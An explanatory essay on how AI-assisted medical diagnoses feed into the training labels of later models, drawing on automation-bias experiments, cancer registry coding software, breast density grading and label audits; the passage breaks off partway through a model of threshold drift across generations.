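# Feedback loops when AI-assisted diagnoses become the training labels of later models

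## How a diagnosis becomes a training label

Most diagnostic AI models learn from diagnoses that doctors have made. A developer gathers scans, microscope slides or written reports, pairs each with the diagnosis in the patient's record, called its label, and trains a model to predict the label. Doctors and disease registries now use these models in daily work, so models have influenced some of the diagnoses in their archives. Developers train later models on these archives, which creates a feedback loop because earlier models helped determine the labels.

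A label is assisted if the person who set it had seen an AI output for that case, or if an AI set it alone. All other labels are unassisted. A generation is one round of training, clinical use, collection of new labels and retraining.

A threshold, the degree of abnormality above which a reader or model calls a case diseased, can pass from one generation to the next. Two pathologists may see the same features in the same mole and still give it different names because their thresholds differ. Developers also set thresholds, often deliberately. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained for Kentucky's cancer registry to pick out the pathology reports the registry needs to count. The plain version missed 2.4% of those reports and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the rest. Weighting the training to miss fewer cancers lowered the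 threshold, and with the same architecture and reports, the figures became 0.3% and 9.7%.

Labels also move a threshold, but less visibly. *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* (Requa, Godard and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that counts a small patch of a skin slide as positive when the model's score for it exceeds 0.8. The cutoff could stay at 0.8 for years while the severity needed to reach it changed, because the model learns to score from the labels. If pathologists begin to call milder lesions malignant, a model trained on their diagnoses will give milder lesions higher scores.

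This would matter little if something independent could check each diagnosis. The reference standard is the method whose result counts as correct when someone evaluates a test or a model. For a bacterial infection, it may be a culture, which either grows bacteria or does not. For cancer, it is usually a person's examination of a sample under a microscope. *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding* (2026) reports that 64% to 97% of cancer cases are verified from tissue or cells. Much of that work depends on visual judgement, and *The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2025) lists counts of dividing cells and the grading of atypia (the abnormal look of cells) among the assessments that vary between pathologists.

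Pathologists nearly all give an obvious invasive tumour the same name, but they agree less on borderline lesions, where the diagnosis often rests only on expert opinion. Requa and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, report agreement as low as 25% on melanocytic lesions, the growths of pigment cells that range from ordinary moles to melanoma. Follow-up rarely settles the disagreement, because the surgeon has usually removed the lesion and nobody can see how it would have developed. The same paper cites evidence that skin pathologists become more likely over time to call lesions malignant rather than atypical. A rise in melanoma diagnoses after a hospital installs a model therefore does not show that the model caused it.

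### One borderline biopsy

Suppose a dermatologist shaves a dark mole from a patient's back. The laboratory stains a thin slice and scans it. A model analyses the scan, circles a region and returns "melanoma in situ", a melanoma still confined to the top layer of the skin. The pathologist would have leaned towards a severely atypical mole, but she looks again at the circled cells, finds the model's reading defensible and signs the report as melanoma in situ. She may well be right, but with a lesion like this it is hard to rule out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement would have been better.

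Once the doctor signs her report, it enters the hospital archive as the record of the diagnosis. Unless the laboratory also logs what AI output she saw and when, the report doesn't show whether she reached the diagnosis without AI.

A copy goes to the state cancer registry, where software uses the text to assign codes for the site in the body, the tissue type, the side of the body and the behaviour of the growth (benign, in situ or invasive). The registry counts melanoma in situ as a cancer case, so the year's total rises by one. It would generally not have counted a severely atypical mole.

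Later, a company or research group draws a dataset from the archive and trains a new model on it, with the scan as the input and the signed diagnosis as the label. One slide has no measurable effect. But if the old model leaned toward malignant on thousands of similar moles, and pathologists went along with it on even a fraction of them, the dataset puts the line between atypical and malignant lower than those pathologists would have put it unaided. The new model learns the lower line and applies it to the next patients' moles.

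In this story, the model influenced the label because a clinician accepted its suggestion. AI could also have influenced the label through the registry's coding software, outlines that a model drew and annotators corrected, or a report that an AI had drafted.

### Clinicians who accept a suggestion

PathologyWatch, a laboratory company, deliberately built the feedback loop into its system, which Requa and colleagues describe. Its model, Mihm, sorts skin slides into five main lesion types and then looks for a subtype. It runs the subtype classifiers from most to least severe and stops at the first match, so a lesion that fits both a severe and a mild subtype is given the severe one. Pathologists don't see the result until they open an overlay. For each slide, a module called the AI Exporter then collects the model's prediction, the labels of the primary and secondary pathologists, any mismatch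 between diagnoses and whether that mismatch matters clinically. These exports are used to train later versions.

The use of daily cases in training shows what such a pairing does. Mihm learned first from 2,188 slides on which people had drawn the lesions by hand. The team then ran it over 5,161 slides from routine work and compared its output with the pathologists' diagnoses:

- Where both found a given lesion type, the model's own map of suspicious regions became the annotation for further training.
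- Where the model found the lesion type and the diagnosis did not, the diagnosis won and the slide counted as negative.
- Where the model missed a lesion type that the diagnosis named, the team pulled the slide out for people to mark up.

A second skin pathologist reviewed the slides that received automatic annotations, and the team dropped any on which the two pathologists disagreed.

Under these rules the human diagnosis decides the label, which slows the feedback loop, but only to the extent that the diagnosis is independent of the model. Once Mihm is in use, a pathologist who opens the overlay before deciding produces an AI-assisted label, and the export fields that Requa and colleagues list do not include whether the overlay was open. Dropping disagreements also has a drawback, because it makes the labels cleaner by removing the borderline slides, where the threshold lies.

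Such loops can still improve a model. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier design at Ohio State University in which radiologists edit a model's findings on brain scans and the edits go back into training. In a simulated deployment, false alarms per patient fell from 14.2 to 9.12 as the pool of annotated scans grew from 93 to 217, while the model still found 90% of the tumours. Each version was tested on scans from the same pool that supplied its training data, so the result shows that more corrected data helped the model match its annotators, but not whether the annotators' own threshold had moved.

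### Software that codes for a registry

The largest working example is SEER, the Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results Program of the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), which gathers cancer statistics from regional registries. Registry staff used to read every pathology report and type in the codes. The NCI worked with the US Department of Energy to develop language models for this coding, under the name MOSSAIC. Three registries (Georgia, Utah and Louisiana) began using the coding model between May and August 2021.

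SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), the December 2025 chapter of its software manual, describes the current procedure. One model decides whether a report concerns a cancer that the registry must count. If not, the software uses the report only to update the patient's follow-up information. If so, another model proposes codes. When that model has the highest level of confidence in the whole report, the software enters the codes automatically. SEER gives an accuracy above 97% for this level. When the model is confident about each field but less confident about the whole report, the software codes most reports and sends a random sample to staff as a quality check. SEER's *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023), a set of workshop slides, puts that sample at 10%. Human coders handle all other reports, as well as any with certain combinations of site and tissue type that registries have asked to see every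 time.

Human checking is therefore uneven. The random sample covers reports in the middle band of confidence, while those with the highest confidence go through without human review. A coder who receives a difficult report sees up to three predictions for each field, ranked by the model's confidence, and can click one to accept it. SEER cautions that all of the predictions may be wrong and that a person needs to read the report. Although the workflow calls this task manual, the resulting code is an assisted label.

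The codes can then be fed back to the models as training data. At the 2023 workshop, a registry employee asked whether manual reviews fed back into the algorithm and was told that there is no automatic loop, but training packages go out twice a year. Only registries that have agreements with Oak Ridge National Laboratory contribute. In the US government's inventory of its AI systems, the Department of Health and Human Services entry *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project* likewise lists data owned by the SEER registries as the training and evaluation data.

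Registry software processes the wording of a diagnosis and does not diagnose patients itself. Its threshold determines, for example, whether "suspicious for melanoma in situ" counts as a case. That threshold affects national statistics and the labels in any dataset that takes them from registry codes.

Kentucky's cancer registry is an unusually well-documented case of one model handing over to the next. Until November 2023, an outside company's filter removed reports before they reached the registry. Since then, a MOSSAIC model trained on reports from Seattle has filtered most of the state's feed. A single specialist quickly sorts the reports that get through, with instructions to keep any that might be cancer. Hands and colleagues trained their new model on about 1.38 million reports with labels of this kind. They sensibly excluded reports that the Seattle model had rejected, because no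 person had confirmed the rejections, but this meant that the new model learned only from reports that an older filter had let through. A filter can therefore influence a later model without producing any of its labels, because it determines which reports a person sees.

The team also checked its labels. Two specialists who had not taken part in the original sorting read 600 reports in full, 300 from each class, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged that 39.8% of the reports concerned a countable cancer, compared with 50% according to the labels. The errors clustered in cancers of rare sites. The labels therefore reflected a lower threshold than careful readers applied, most plausibly because the original specialist was told to keep doubtful reports, though the audit cannot separate the effect of that instruction from any effect of the filters.

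The main attraction of automated coding is speed. SEER normally allows 22 months between the end of a diagnosis year and the first submission of its cases. According to the NCI, registries first reported 2023 diagnoses in November 2025, and the public data followed in April 2026. *Toward real-time reporting of cancer incidence* (Chen, Negoita and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot that cut the 22 months to two. Software turned pathology reports into provisional tumour records, and statisticians adjusted the totals for cases still to come. The adjusted rates were close to those from the 22-month submissions. In their review, *The role of artificial intelligence in advancing population-based cancer registration*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that relying on this workflow alone could leave too little room for thorough validation. The concern is fair, because later models train on the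 individual codes, and matching totals are weak evidence that those codes are correct, since false and missed cases can cancel out.

### Annotators who correct outlines, and AI that drafts text

To train a model that measures tumours, someone must label the scans by tracing each tumour on each slice, and correcting a machine's tracing is much faster than starting afresh. Rojas-Pizarro, Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues (2026), in *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks*, traced tumours in scans of 22 cancer patients at a hospital in Santiago, Chile. For the 14 patients in the training set, a trainee radiologist drew a box around each lesion and a general-purpose model, MedSAM, filled in the outline. Trainees corrected the outline, senior radiologists finalised it, and the team retrained MedSAM after every batch. The outlines needed less correction with each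 round.

Fewer corrections could mean that the model had improved or that the annotators had grown used to accepting its outlines. When a lesion's edge fades gradually into normal tissue, it is hard to tell which from the corrected outlines alone. To guard against this, Rojas-Pizarro and colleagues had two senior radiologists outline the lesions of the other eight patients from scratch, and they tested the model against those outlines after every round of retraining. The abstract nonetheless describes all 1,246 lesions as "manually segmented". A developer who downloads the collection and reads only the abstract would assume that every outline was drawn without AI assistance, which is one reason why it matters to record how each label was made.

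Drafting text is the least direct way for a model to influence later labels. *Synoptic reporting by summarizing cancer pathology reports using large language models* (Rajaganapathy, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) is about turning pathologists' prose into synoptic reports, which list the findings under fixed headings. A model that summarises reports does not see the slide or make a diagnosis, but its wording could still shift a diagnostic threshold. If the pathologist wrote that melanoma in situ "cannot be excluded" and the summary lists melanoma in situ, anyone who later extracts labels from the summary will record a doubtful case as a firm one. Later language models may also train on the drafted text itself, which raises problems beyond the label.

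### How common the routes are

US registries routinely use a model to code pathology reports. By February 2023, 16 registries used the MOSSAIC coding model, and it had become the default in SEER's software. *Path-BigBird* (2024) reports that the production model automatically extracts information from about 25% of records. NCI slides presented in 2024 give 23% to 27% of pathology reports, in a programme that covers 48% of the US population. The workload has grown since. Minutes of an April 2025 meeting (SEER, 2025) record that more registries were moving their pathology reports into the system, that several were adding unfiltered feeds, and that managers would soon be able to mark whole batches of reports as non-reportable using the models' output. In January 2026, SEER issued requirements for a February 2026 data submission, a date that fits the two-month schedule.

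Software alone codes a quarter of the reports, but the share of AI-assisted labels is higher because coders also see the model's predictions for the reports that reach them. In a registry with this workflow, most codes for electronic pathology reports are probably assisted.

The examples of the other routes give the size of single projects, so they don't show how widely hospitals use those routes. PathologyWatch tested Mihm on 3,821 slides from about one month of ordinary work in 2021, so a single laboratory can produce tens of thousands of potential labels a year. The Chilean collection covers 22 patients, but a public dataset can be used to train many models. Ohio State's figures come from a simulation, and the work of Rajaganapathy and colleagues is a research study.

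Through each of these routes, a model's threshold can affect its successor's training data, though people can still overrule the model to some extent at each one. If they rely enough on their own judgement, successive shifts in the threshold might get smaller until it settles slightly away from its original value. If they defer to the model, or if each new model adds its own bias, the shift could grow with every round of retraining.

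## What AI assistance does to a label

The pathologist who signed the report of melanoma in situ had seen the model's suggestion, so her label would count as assisted even if the suggestion had made no difference to her. But how much of the old model's threshold a later model can learn from the archive depends on how strongly the AI output influences the diagnosis.

The adoption weight, w, expresses this as a number from 0 to 1: the share of the recorded threshold that comes from the model and not from the reader's own judgement. Psychologists who study how people take advice use an almost identical measure, the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied to pathology. The experimenter records a reader's first estimate I, shows the advice A and records the final estimate F. Then

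w = (F − I) / (A − I), or equivalently F = (1 − w)I + wA.

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, then sees a model's estimate of 40% and settles on 28%, w is 0.4.

The same arithmetic applies to a threshold. Suppose a reader calls a lesion diseased when its severity s exceeds t_R, and the model uses a lower threshold, t_M. If she gives weight w to the lesion's distance above the model's threshold and 1 − w to its distance above her own, she calls it diseased when (1 − w)(s − t_R) + w(s − t_M) is positive, which is when s exceeds (1 − w)t_R + w·t_M. The threshold recorded in the archive therefore lies a fraction w of the way from hers to the model's. With t_R at 6 on a ten-point scale, t_M at 5 and w at 0.4, it is 5.6. Many readers don't blend the two judgments and simply accept or reject the model's. A reader who copies the model on four cases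 in ten and ignores it on the other six has no single threshold, but if lesions of every severity between 5 and 6 are equally common, she calls as many of them diseased as a reader who blends.

### Agreeing, being corrected and giving way

A signed label that matches the model's output can come about in three ways. For the borderline mole, they look like this:

| What happened | Unaided reading | AI output | Signed label | Correct diagnosis |
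|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader agreed independently | Melanoma in situ | Melanoma in situ | Melanoma in situ | Either |
| The model corrected the reader | Atypical mole | Melanoma in situ | Melanoma in situ | Melanoma in situ |
| The reader gave way | Atypical mole | Melanoma in situ | Melanoma in situ | Atypical mole |

An archive keeps the signed label and, at best, the AI output, and those two columns are identical in every row. The reader's unaided reading distinguishes independent agreement from the other two cases and, with the AI output and the signed label, is enough to calculate w. Judging whether a change was for the better also requires knowing the correct diagnosis.

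The distinction affects how researchers count automation bias. In a simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion, including mistakes the trainees would have made without it. Rosbach and colleagues use a stricter rule, counting a case only when the unaided reading was right and both the AI and the assisted reading were wrong. Even this rule probably counts a few errors the AI didn't cause, because people often give different answers when they see the same image twice without AI. The experiment had no group that read everything twice without AI, so the number of these errors is unknown.

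### How strongly readers follow a model

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests can miss a mutation if too little of the sample is tumour. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25%. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with a real model's estimates beside the images. The model was very accurate on about half of the patches and often wrong on the rest. A ten-second countdown added time pressure for half of the patches in each round.

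A regression of the final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the reader's own first estimate and 0.44 to the model's. The model's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Readers and model were looking at the same images, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. This makes the split between the two weights less certain than it looks, but w was probably near a half. Rosbach and colleagues cite a similar figure, 0.54, from a study of general practitioners who judged cancer risk with AI help, and about 0.3 as typical when people take advice in general. The model still influenced readers when it was badly wrong, but less strongly.

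The model reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The results were less favourable at the 25% line, where an estimate becomes a decision. In 67 of the 560 assisted readings, the participant crossed to the model's side of the line. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 overturned a right answer. That difference could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the improvement in average accuracy carried over to the category, which is often what is kept in a dataset.

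The reported automation bias rate of 7% divides the 38 by all 560 readings, including the many in which the model was right and there was no error to accept. It therefore understates how often readers accepted a wrong answer when they were given one. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report of the same experiment, adds that participants had no clinical background on the patients and may have taken less care than they do at work.

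Only 67 of 560 readings switched category, despite a weight near a half, because moving an estimate halfway towards the model's changes the category only when the case is close to the 25% line or the model is far off. Most samples are plainly above or below 25%, so they stay on the same side. The labels that do change are therefore mostly those of borderline cases, from which the next model learns where the threshold is.

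Mammogram readers gave way far more often in an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images, with suggestions from what they took to be an AI system. For the first 10 mammograms every suggestion was correct, which gave the readers reason to trust it. Among the next 40, the experimenters planted 12 wrong ones. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), had nine readers look at 20 brain scans with and without AI, some of which carried false AI findings of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Both studies divided their readers by experience:

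| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: AI right | AI wrong | Brain scans called unremarkable: no AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Every mammogram came with an AI suggestion, so the gap between the two columns combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and is larger than the harm alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) also points out that the AI was simulated and that the study's results can't be applied directly to practice. A product that was wrong on 12 cases in 40 would probably lose its users' trust within weeks. The aneurysm study does compare each reader with and without AI, but its percentages are based on 30 readings per group.

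Together, though, the two studies make it likely that w depends heavily on who is reading. In a teaching hospital where trainees write the first draft, the model may influence the archived labels more than an experiment with senior staff would suggest. When the wrong suggestion in Dratsch's study was a higher category than the truth, inexperienced readers followed it more than either of the other groups did, and labels made that way lower the threshold.

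A model can also raise a reader's threshold by marking nothing. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers interpret mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) gives the results for 60 cases. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) dropped from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed they also looked at those images slightly less intently when using the tool.

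False alarms had the opposite effect from the one Dratsch and colleagues saw. In the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, the readers' specificity, the share of healthy cases they did not flag, rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious unaided. When the tool marked it too, but with scores of only 35% and 10%, only two readers still did. The low scores seem to have reassured them, which may help explain the rise. A suggestion's effect on the label therefore depends partly on how the software displays it, so two hospitals could use the same model with the same internal threshold and still accumulate different labels.

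### Breast density in routine use

Readers in experiments know they are being watched, and few experiments include more than a few dozen cases. Breast density grading provides evidence from routine practice. Dense tissue appears white on a mammogram, can hide a tumour and is itself a marker of higher cancer risk. Radiologists grade it by eye, and their results vary widely. *Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability* cites a study of 30 US radiology facilities in which the share of mammograms that individual readers called dense ranged from 6.3% to 84.5%.

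Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Mammographic Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning*, trained a model on 41,479 mammograms, using the density grades that radiologists had originally given them. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two sets of grades match no more often than chance and 1 when they match completely. On mammograms held back from training, the model's agreement was 0.67 with the original, unassisted grades and 0.78 with grades that a panel of five radiologists settled jointly. Massachusetts General Hospital then put the model into daily use, and eight radiologists read 10,763 mammograms while able to see its grades. Agreement rose to 0.85, and the radiologists accepted 94% of the model's dense-or-not-dense grades.

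The readers and mammograms differed between these comparisons, so part of the rise could come from the eight radiologists being more consistent than the earlier readers were on average. But the assisted readers agreed with the model more closely than the joint panel did, and a joint panel is about as consistent as human grading gets. The simplest explanation is that seeing the model's grade shifted the radiologists' own grades toward it. The size of that shift can't be determined, because nobody recorded their grades before they saw the model's.

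In the Radiological Society of North America's article *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density*, Constance Lehman notes that the 6% of grades that radiologists rejected were not necessarily the model's mistakes, because density is a visual and subjective judgement. The same reasoning applies to the 94% they accepted, because a radiologist's acceptance doesn't make a grade correct when the radiologist has no firmer standard than the model.

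A comparison with a hospital that did not have the model comes closer to isolating its effect. *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density* (Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues, 2022) covers 85,124 screening mammograms from three sites in the first nine months of 2017 and of 2019. Two of the sites introduced the model in between. The odds of a "dense" grade fell to 0.93 and 0.81 times their earlier level at those two sites, and rose to 1.13 times at the third, which never used it. If the odds would otherwise have changed by the same proportion at all three sites, the model cut them by roughly 18% and 28% at the two sites that adopted it.

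One comparison site is weak support for that "if", and the rise there only just reached statistical significance. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a model in ordinary use can change the labels a hospital produces. Such a change has practical consequences, since 38 US states required notification of women with dense breasts when the study appeared. The result doesn't show whether the new grades are better. Dontchos and colleagues write hopefully of accurate density assessments, but no measurement independent of the radiologists' visual judgment shows which of the two years' grades were more accurate.

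### Reading over a computer's ECG report

Doctors have far longer experience with automatic readings of the electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The software prints a provisional interpretation, and a physician edits and signs it. Much of this software follows fixed rules and does not learn from the signed reports, so it creates no feedback loop, but the edits show how people handle a machine's drafts over many years.

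*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018) analysed 9,000 ECG readings by doctors in specialist training in a laboratory setting. When the automatic diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell by 43% among those training in cardiology and by 59% among the others.

The largest record of everyday editing comes from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, where Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the software's draft with the signed report for 159,630 ECGs. Physicians changed 31.3% of the drafts. The rate fell unevenly from 42% in 2011–12 to 18% in 2023. Newer versions of the software probably explain part of the decline, as the researchers suggest, but growing trust in the software among physicians would have the same effect. The signed reports fit both explanations, as did the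 falling number of outlines corrected by the annotators in Santiago.

Physicians deleted terms for poor blood supply and infarction 7,290 times and added them only 869 times. For abnormal rhythms, they made 6,589 additions and 4,971 deletions, so they were willing to add what the software had left out. The software may over-call heart attacks and miss few, or a printed "inferior infarct" may prompt a second look that a missing one does not. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) reports that about 39% of the software's readings for 526 patients were wrong, with missed findings and false alarms about equally common. That figure covers all diagnoses, so it doesn't show which explanation is right for infarction, but it makes a large number of uncorrected misses plausible. The Nottingham readers similarly dismissed false alarms and overlooked cancers the tool had not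 marked.

Physicians often leave a software error uncorrected even when it is printed on the ECG report. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG software had reported one of these two rhythm disorders. The report was false for 89 of them, and physicians did not correct it in 36 of those cases. Twelve patients received anticoagulant drugs they did not need. In a training dataset, the 36 uncorrected errors would appear as physician-confirmed cases.

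### The case that assisted labels are better

Unassisted readings, the point of comparison so far, are often unsound, and a defender of assisted labels can argue strongly from that. Human readers are inconsistent, while a model makes its own errors but gives the same answer to the same image every time. If reader and model make independent errors of similar size, weighting them equally halves the variance of the error, so a w of 0.5 is the best policy available rather than a sign of weakness. On this view, labels from before AI are the ones to worry about, and a developer who discards assisted labels in favour of older ones is choosing worse data.

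The errors in older labels can be considerable. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines labels from a nationwide Chinese screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Certified graders had labelled 736,083 photographs as needing referral or not. The team ran a model on all of them and drew random samples of the photographs on which the model and the label disagreed. Two ophthalmologists who knew neither answer reviewed these samples, and a senior colleague broke ties.

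When the graders had chosen "refer" and the model had predicted "don't refer", the ophthalmologists overturned 560 of 880 labels, or 64%. The most common reason for a false "refer" on a healthy eye was severe short-sightedness, which changes how the retina looks. When the graders had chosen "don't refer" and the model had predicted "refer", the ophthalmologists overturned only 140 of 2,710 labels, about 5%. Scaled up to the whole dataset, these rates imply about 8,900 wrong labels, or 1.2% of the total. Because positive cases were rare, correcting even this small share of labels raised the model's estimated sensitivity from 79.6% to 92.1%.

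The masking makes this persuasive, because the ophthalmologists could not defer to a model whose answers they had not seen. They agreed with it on most of the disputed referrals but disagreed with it on nearly all of the disputed all-clears. Revising the dataset to match their verdicts would have improved its labels, and nobody would have found the errors without the model.

Another example is MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 11,000 questions whose labels AI had largely produced. Each requires a language model to work out a medical risk score from a patient's notes. The benchmark's makers had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts, then used scripts to calculate the scores. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate the answers five times without seeing the originals. They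 accepted a new label when at least four runs gave the same or nearly the same answer. They estimate that at least 27% of the original test labels were wrong or belonged to questions with no computable answer. Three physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases, most from scratch and without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physicians' answers in 37 cases, and the original labels matched in 10.

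Ye and colleagues also showed that a model trained on faulty labels picks up their errors. They trained one copy of a small language model on the old labels and another on the new. On the 50 physician-labelled questions, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 52% and the other 38%. The team had picked those questions because the labels clashed, so the gap is wider than it would be on typical questions. On the larger test set, scored against the new labels, it was about 9 points. The study offers evidence both for and against AI-assisted labelling. An AI had introduced many of the errors, and nobody noticed them while the benchmark went into wide use, but a better AI, with physicians independently checking its work, found a good part of them.

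More human involvement doesn't always help, either. *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2021) tested a model that detects blood samples drawn from the wrong patient by comparing the results with earlier results recorded for the same patient. The experimenters simulated the mix-ups by computer, so they knew every right answer. The model alone was correct on 92.5% of 510 sets of results. When laboratory staff reviewed its predictions and made the final decision, accuracy fell to 81.2% because they deferred to the model too little. Half of the test samples were mix-ups, far more than in any real laboratory, so the percentages are a limited guide to daily work. Still, giving a model's output little weight keeps more of its errors out of the labels, but also more of its corrections.

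### Re-reading only the disagreements

The defence therefore works when someone checks the disputed labels independently. Projects often take a shortcut in which the model flags labels that differ from its output, and the original labellers review them with that output on the screen.

*Assessment of dysplasia in bone marrow smear with convolutional neural network* (Mori, Kaji and colleagues, 2020) describes unusually openly how experts revised their labels after seeing a model's output. Dysplasia is the abnormal look of blood-forming cells, and pathologists diagnose myelodysplastic syndrome, a serious blood disease, partly by counting such cells. Two experts together graded 1,797 cells from 0 (normal) to 3 for the loss of granules that certain white blood cells normally contain. The team trained a model on these grades and found that some of its apparent errors were the experts' mistakes.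 They then repeated a process they call "doctor in the loop". In each round, the experts reviewed the cells on which the model disagreed with them, with its output in view, and corrected any grades they now thought wrong. The engineers then retrained the model on the corrected grades.

The experts changed over 10% of the disputed grades, and the number of cells with reduced granules rose from 125 to 134. Mori and colleagues take this as evidence that the model complemented human labelling. They may well be right, since the two experts seem to have kept most of their original grades rather than simply deferring to the model, and one was a central reviewer for a national research group. Some of the corrections probably fixed slips that anyone would make after grading hundreds of cells.

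But the procedure made this result almost inevitable. When the label is yes or no and only disagreements are reviewed, every label that changes must change to the model's answer. Each change therefore raises agreement between the labels and the model, whether the experts corrected a mistake or merely deferred to the model. Experts can be asked several times to reconsider a grade that differs from the model's, but they are never asked to reconsider one that matches it.

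Suppose the experts and the model each get 50 of 1,000 cells wrong, including 20 that both get wrong. The review then covers 60 cells, 30 where only the experts were wrong and 30 where only the model was.

- If the experts reconsider perfectly, they fix their own 30 errors and leave the other 30 alone. The 20 shared errors remain, and model and labels now agree on them with nothing left to raise suspicion.
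- If they also give way on 10 of the cells where they had been right, the labels end up with 30 errors. This is still fewer than the 50 they started with, but the model now shares every one of them.

In both cases the labels improve, but the remaining errors become harder to find. What matters most is how many errors the reader and model share, and that number is likely to be high when the model learned from the same people who review it. If the two experts had been slightly too quick to call a cell abnormal, the model would have learned to do the same and would not have flagged the error. Averaging the reader's and model's thresholds removes only the errors that differ between them. If both set the threshold half a grade too low, the recorded threshold is half a grade too low at every value of the adoption weight w.

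Small shifts in the count can change the diagnosis, which requires that at least 10% of the cells in a lineage look abnormal. The review raised the number of cells counted as abnormal by 7%, and a rise of that size would move a patient from 9.5% to just over 10%. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that the review was not independent, that this may have biased the labels, and that there is no gold standard for dysplasia.

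The retinopathy study and the MedCalc-Bench audit can both miss errors when the answers they compare match, though their reviewers were masked and so under no pressure to agree. Wang and colleagues checked only disagreements, leaving about 669,000 photographs on which graders and model agreed unexamined, so 1.2% is best read as a minimum. Their model had learned from a separate set of images, which makes shared habits less likely than in the bone marrow project. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their five runs came from one model, so if it consistently misread a scoring rule, all five would agree on the wrong answer. Having people re-read a random sample of the agreed cases without seeing the existing labels would close much of this gap with modest effort.

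### When a moved label is a correction

Judging whether a changed label is a correction requires evidence that neither the reader nor the model has influenced. In the blood-sample experiment, the experimenters knew which samples they had swapped, so they could tell whether each change of mind was right. The tumour-cell experiment used cell-by-cell annotations, which were also made by humans, but slowly and carefully, and without the model under test. The masked ophthalmologists provide a weaker standard still, because they had only the same photographs as the graders. Their verdicts correct slips and misreadings but would not reveal a threshold that the whole profession had set too low.

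Even careful experts have no agreed cutoff for breast density, dysplasia or borderline moles. If a radiologist used to call 60% of mammograms dense and calls 40% dense after using a model, her rate may now be closer to her colleagues'. This consistency is useful, because the letter a woman gets about her breast density shouldn't depend on who read her mammogram. But it doesn't make 40% the true figure, since a model that moved every reader towards 50% would make them just as consistent.

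Some conditions have several outside standards that conflict. *The problem with the 'truth'* (Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict for endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Scans show ovarian cysts and deep growths well but miss superficial ones. Surgeons can see superficial growths but overlook deep ones under scar tissue. Microscopy covers only the tissue the surgeon removed, and some typical growths don't meet its criteria. Suppose a model leads radiologists to report more deep endometriosis, and surgery then finds nothing in some of those patients. The labels could be false alarms, or the surgeons could have missed what the scan showed. If the hospital kept the radiologists' first readings, it can calculate how far its labels have moved, but clinicians have to decide which of the three methods to trust before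 anyone can call the change an improvement.

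## How a threshold moves from one generation to the next

In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, readers gave the model's estimate about half the weight in their own final estimates. A hospital that retrains its model on these readings repeats this step many times. Whether the threshold settles depends on how far each new model departs from its training labels and on whether the readers' own standard stays the same.

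As a hypothetical example, suppose that severity scores follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Unaided readers call a lesion diseased when its severity exceeds h = 1.5, which is true of 6.7% of cases. A developer who prefers false alarms to missed cancers trains the first model on these readers' labels but sets its threshold b = 0.1 lower, at 1.4. Each later developer also sets the threshold 0.1 below the one in the current labels.

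If one generation's labels have the threshold t, the next model's threshold is t − b. Readers give the model weight w and their own standard weight 1 − w, so the new labels have the threshold

t′ = w(t − b) + (1 − w)h.

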